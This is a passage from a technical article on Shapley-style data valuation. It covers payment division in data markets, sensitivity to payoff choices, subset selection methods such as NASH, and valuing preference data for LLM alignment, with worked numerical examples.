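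Under rules that drop the efficiency axiom, total payments can be far from the fee. In the earlier case, 1,000 examples together raise accuracy by 0.396. If an analyst pays $90,000 for this gain, payments at that rate total $90,000 under the Shapley values, about $3,500 under the Banzhaf values, and more than $1 million under the Beta(16,1) values. Rescaling would correct these totals, but the payments would then depend on whether the market divided several analysts' fees separately or together. Jia and colleagues want additivity partly to avoid this, since it lets a market work out the shares for each application that uses the same records and add them up.

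Full division also requires the market to charge anyone whose share is negative. In the earlier split of a $90,000 fee among A, B and C, a market that could not charge C $10,000 would have to pay A and B $100,000 in total or reduce their payments.

The analyst may also want a share. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019), a second paper by the same group, compares a game among the data owners with a "composite" game in which the analyst is also a player and any coalition without the analyst earns nothing. The analyst adds V_k − V_0 on average when joining k sources, so the analyst's Shapley value is the average of these gains over k = 0 to n. In the three-source example, this is (0 + 0.133 + 0.193 + 0.27)/4 ≈ 0.149. A and B get 0.069 each and C gets −0.0175. The shares still sum to 0.27, but more than half goes to the analyst.

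The analyst's share grows with more data. With 1,000 examples, the analyst gets about 0.381 of the 0.396, which leaves less than 4% of the fee for the data owners. In the paper's experiment with a nearest-neighbour classifier on dog and fish images, the analyst's value also rose as more contributors joined, and the average contributor's value fell. The axiom does not settle whether the analyst counts as a player, just as it does not settle whether to treat owners or single points as players.

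### From accuracy to money

Most market designs divide a performance score, although analysts pay in dollars. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes designs that measure performance as accuracy for classification, or one minus the typical prediction error for regression, and pay each seller according to its Shapley value. This assumes that every additional point of accuracy is worth the same amount of money.

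If that is true, the conversion doesn't matter. By linearity, multiplying every payoff by the same number of dollars multiplies every share by that number, and adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing. Any other conversion changes the marginal contributions by different factors, so it changes the proportions as well. The table shows the three-source example under four fee schedules:

| Fee | A | B | C | Sum |
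|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the gain in accuracy | $50,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 | $90,000 |
| Proportional to the square of the gain | $52,700 | $52,700 | −$15,400 | $90,000 |
| $90,000 if the expected accuracy is at least 0.75 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| $90,000 if the delivered model scores at least 0.75 | $30,000 | $30,000 | −$15,000 | $45,000 |

The last two rows differ because training is random. Suppose, as before, that the model trained on all three sources scores 0.74 or 0.80 with equal probability. Its expected accuracy of 0.77 is above the threshold, but it earns the fee only half the time. The amount to divide is therefore the expected fee, $45,000, not the $90,000 that a model scoring 0.77 would earn. C's share is negative because A and B could earn the $90,000 with certainty, and adding C cuts the probability to one half. The operator therefore has to convert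 each run's score into money before averaging over the runs.

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, see revenue models as a promising basis for payment because these models describe what a coalition could earn. One such model is net benefit, a standard measure for medical tests, which multiplies false alarms by a cost and subtracts the result from correct detections. Diehl and Wilson also warn that uncertainty about costs and revenues gives the analyst new choices.

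Suppose source X always raises the rate of correct detections by 0.10 and the rate of false alarms by 0.06, while source Y raises them by 0.06 and 0.02. If a false alarm lowers the payoff by as much as a correct detection raises it, each source contributes 0.04, and they split the fee equally. If a false alarm lowers the payoff by 1.5 times as much, X contributes 0.01 and Y contributes 0.03, so X gets a quarter of the fee.

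### How much the payoff choice moves the payments

Diehl and Wilson tested how far such choices can shift the values on five datasets, three for classification and two for regression. They varied one choice at a time:

- **Small coalitions.** Many algorithms fail on a handful of examples, so the analyst has to decide what score a tiny coalition gets. Diehl and Wilson gave every coalition below a cutoff the score of an untrained model, and moved the cutoff between zero and 10% of the data.
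- **The scale of the score.** For regression, they used either the mean squared error or its square root. Both measures rank any two models the same way.
- **The cost of errors.** For classification, they used net benefit with 100 different costs, in which a false alarm cost between 1 and 1.5 times what a detection was worth.

Payments here are measured in units of the average payment, to keep the budget the same. On a credit dataset, the choice of cutoff alone could raise the median data point's payment by about 5 times the average payment, and some points' payments by up to 15 times the average.

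In the three-source example, if an analyst decides that one source is too little to train on and gives every single-source coalition the baseline score of 0.50, the Shapley values of A and B fall from 0.15 to 0.117, and C's rises from −0.03 to 0.037. C now gets credit for lifting A from 0.50 to 0.64, although A reached 0.70 alone before the change. The values still sum to 0.27, because the cutoff does not affect the scores of the full dataset or the empty set. Efficiency limits changes to the total but not how the analyst's choices divide it among the sources.

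A dishonest analyst can easily find the treatment of small coalitions that most favours a group. The analyst estimates the group's average contributions at each coalition size under every possible treatment, then picks the best treatment for each size. Net benefit is even easier to exploit. By the Shapley value's linearity, a group's total value is its value for detections minus the penalty for an error times its value for false alarms. This total is linear in the penalty, so the best choice for the group is always the highest or lowest penalty the analyst can defend.

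### Rankings under different payoffs

An engineer who inspects the lowest-valued 10% of the data can ignore the total, because only the ranking matters. But deleting every point with a negative value depends on the level of the values, as C's change of sign shows.

The order is also sensitive to the payoff. When a filter removed the lowest 10% of data points in Diehl and Wilson's experiments, between 2% and 5% of all the points were kept under one payoff and removed under another. The Banzhaf ranking was much steadier than the Shapley ranking when they changed the treatment of small coalitions, because the Banzhaf value gives those coalitions very little weight. It was about as unstable as the Shapley ranking when they changed the scale of the score or the penalty for errors.

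Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, compared two standard scores for classifiers, accuracy and F1. Unlike accuracy, F1 ignores the negative cases that a model gets right. They valued 100 training examples from each of eight datasets under both scores and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The table shows five of the datasets:

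| Dataset | Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, the examples that the Shapley value ranks highest for accuracy tend to rank low for F1. A single change to a model can lower its accuracy and raise its F1. Suppose that 10 of 50 test patients are ill and a model flags two patients, both of them ill. Its accuracy is 0.84 and its F1 is 0.33. After training on one more example, it flags five patients, three of them ill. Its accuracy falls to 0.82, while its F1 rises to 0.40.

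The Banzhaf rankings agreed better than the Shapley rankings on seven of the eight datasets, but not on Pol, so the advantage depends on the data. Tamine and colleagues trace it to the coalition sizes at which the two scores give similar credit. On the Titanic data, these are the middle sizes, where the Banzhaf value puts nearly all its weight.

Choices made before training also matter. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, removed some entries from nine tables of data, handled the gaps with each of 12 common methods, and valued the resulting data. In one case, deleting the incomplete columns and predicting the missing entries from the other columns gave Shapley rankings of the same records with a Kendall correlation of only 0.32. Part of this disagreement may be estimation noise.

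They also found that filtering by value can remove rare cases. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of the runs succeeded, and the failed runs had lower Shapley estimates. Removing the lowest-valued data therefore left even fewer failed runs. Naggita and LaChance propose that anyone who publishes data values should also publish the choices behind them, and doubt that the values are suitable for setting prices.

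Dropping efficiency has mixed effects on this problem. It permits rules that ignore the most doubtful payoffs, such as the leave-one-out value, which doesn't depend on small coalitions. The leave-one-out ranking also stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the models, such as taking a square root. But its rankings were almost unrepeatable in Wang and Jia's experiment with noisy training.

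Dropping the axiom also lets the analyst choose the weights. In the earlier four-source example, G ranks above H under the Shapley value and below it under the Banzhaf value, so an analyst who favours H can choose the Banzhaf value without changing the payoff. Rules also become harder to compare. Wang and Jia judge robustness by rankings because semivalues with different totals have different scales, so the same absolute change can be large for one rule and small for another.

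### Choosing a training set

A developer who can train on only m examples might choose the m with the highest Shapley values. This worked well in some experiments but no better than random selection in others. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Jiachen Wang and colleagues explain why.

Somebody who knows only the Shapley values may have to judge which of two datasets would produce the better model. One way to score their method is to add its worst-case chance of being right when the first dataset is at least as good to its worst-case chance of being right when the second is better. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It has been proved that no method that uses only the Shapley values can score above 1 if the payoffs can be anything.

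The Shapley calculation compresses 2^n − 1 payoffs into n numbers, so very different games can have the same values. Their example has three clients and a test set with equal parts on three topics:

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client knows a different topic | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Clients 1 and 2 know the same two topics, client 3 the other | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

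In both games, every client has a Shapley value of 1/3. In the first game, every pair of clients is equally good. In the second, clients 1 and 3 together are much better than clients 1 and 2 together, but nobody could learn this from the values.

The efficiency axiom does not cause this, because the Banzhaf values, which do not satisfy it, are also 1/3 for every client in both games. The leave-one-out values differ here, but Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to both rules, so leave-one-out fails in other games. In the earlier example with the copies D and E, it ranks the weaker source F above both.

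A fixed ranking may be unable to select the best set of every size, whatever the scores behind it add up to. In the four-source example, the best single source is G, with an accuracy of 0.66, and the best pairs are H with K and H with L, at 0.74. A ranking that puts G first therefore cannot select either of the best pairs.

For a single subset size, values that select the best subset always exist, such as 1 for each of its members and 0 for the rest, but assigning them requires solving the selection problem first. In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a version of this idea, looking for the best order in which to add the data and defining each point's value by its place in that order. In the four-source example, if the aim is the highest total accuracy over all the steps, the order starts with G and then H,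 which together reach 0.72, a little below the best pair. Finding the best order exactly is impractical for large datasets, because the number of subsets to consider doubles with every additional point.

### Payoffs for which the ranking works

The theorem allows any payoffs at all, while those of real models have more structure. Jiachen Wang and colleagues identify a class for which the Shapley ranking always selects the best subset. Each point i has a fixed weight w_i, and the payoff depends only on the sum of the weights:

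v(S) = f(w_0 + the sum of w_i over the members of S),

where f never decreases. If w_i is at least w_j, replacing j by i never lowers the payoff of any coalition. The difference between the Shapley values of i and j is a weighted average of such replacements, so i ranks at least as high as j, and the top m points form a best subset of size m.

This argument requires only that the weights on coalitions be positive, so it also works for the Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values and does not depend on efficiency. The leave-one-out value never reverses the order of two points in this class either, but it can give a good point and a bad one the same value.

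The class describes some real methods, such as classifiers in which each training example adds a fixed vote for or against the right answer to a test question. Datasets with many wrong labels are similar, because replacing a bad example with a good one nearly always helps.

The experimental results are consistent with this account. When no labels were wrong, the data with the highest Shapley values were only slightly better than random subsets, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, the highest-valued data matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. The account also explains why Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value could do well at finding flipped labels without being reliable for choosing among clean data.

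Wang and colleagues suggest fitting a payoff of this form to the scores already collected and checking the fitting error before trusting the ranking. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different amounts of label noise, selection tended to be better when this error was smaller.

Chi and colleagues give another guarantee, for payoffs that never fall as points are added and have diminishing returns. If a point's contribution can shrink by at most a fraction c between the empty set and the full dataset, the top m points achieve at least (1 − c)² of the best possible payoff. With 1,000 examples, contributions shrink by more than 99.9%, so the guarantee is less than a millionth of the best possible payoff.

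### Keeping one value per test question

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) present NASH, a method that gives each training point a separate Shapley value for every validation example instead of a single number. The payoff is 1 if the model gets that example right and 0 if it does not. The sum of a subset's values for one example is a good guide to whether a model trained on the subset will get that example right. They prove a version of this under the assumption that a training point either never hurts or never helps on a given example, which they found was rarely violated.

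Averaging these separate values over the validation examples would bring back the ordinary Shapley value. NASH instead passes each total through a curve that flattens as the total grows, and then adds up the results:

score of a subset M = the sum, over validation examples, of [1 − exp(−λ × M's total for that example)],

where λ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Further data on a question that the subset already answers well add little, so the method looks for data that help with the remaining questions.

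The second game in the clients table shows the difference. Clients 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 on both of the topics they share, where client 3 has 0. Client 3 has a value of 1 on the last topic. With λ = 1 and one validation example per topic, clients 1 and 2 together score 0.632 + 0.632 = 1.26, while clients 1 and 3 score 0.393 + 0.393 + 0.632 = 1.42. NASH therefore chooses the better pair, as it would for any positive λ in this example.

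The method needs no extra training, because computing a model's accuracy already involves checking every validation example. NASH then adds one point at a time, always the one that raises the score most. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training points with 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds once the values were computed. However, the method has to store 100 million values in this case instead of 20,000.

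Tian and colleagues tested NASH on tabular data with logistic regression and on text with the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B. NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every subset size, on clean data and on data with added label noise. The team measured validation accuracy, the same kind of score NASH optimises, so its advantage on new data could be smaller.

NASH also improved selection with the Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. Among the rules combined with it, those that consider many coalition sizes did better than leave-one-out, and Beta(4,1) had an advantage for very small subsets. Efficiency has only a minor role. It fixes the sum of the values for each validation example, which helps to set the scale of the curve, but the developer tunes λ anyway.

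### Valuing preference data

Developers align language models (adjust them to behave as people want) partly with preference data. Each item is a prompt with two answers and a label marking the better one. The data usually come from several sources, and computing exact Shapley values for nine sources would take 511 training runs, one for each nonempty coalition.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, need only nine. They train one model on each source and record how much the source changes an answer's log-probability compared with the base model. To predict the log-probability under a coalition's model, they add its members' changes to the base model's log-probability. For example, suppose the base model favours one answer over another by 0.2 in log-probability. If training on source 1 alone raises this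 margin to 0.5 and training on source 2 alone lowers it to −0.1, the changes cancel and the predicted margin for the coalition of both is 0.2.

They prove that this works for a family of training methods if the sources are used one after another and each stage reaches its exact optimum. Real training stops earlier, so they checked the predictions by training four small base models on coalitions of three, six and nine sources. The errors were at most twice the difference between repeated runs of the same training.

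For each test prompt, the base model generates 16 answers, one is chosen using the coalition's predicted scores, and a separate reward model grades it. The coalition's payoff is the average of these grades. The sources' values were broadly consistent across three reward models. Several sources had values near zero, and under one of the reward models, the values of two collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, differed noticeably from the rest.

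The Shapley values add up to the gain from all nine sources over the base model, as efficiency requires. But this is the gain of a predicted model that chooses among 16 fixed answers. Anyone using the values to divide a deployed model's revenue would have to show that this gain is proportional to the deployed model's gain.

The nine trained models are enough to compute any semivalue, because only the weights on the 512 payoffs change. Since computation gave no reason to prefer one semivalue over another, Tamine and colleagues chose the Shapley weights for their efficiency property. With other weights, the values can no longer be interpreted as parts of one total. A developer who only wants to rank the sources can compute the Banzhaf and leave-one-out values from the same payoffs and check whether the order stays the same.
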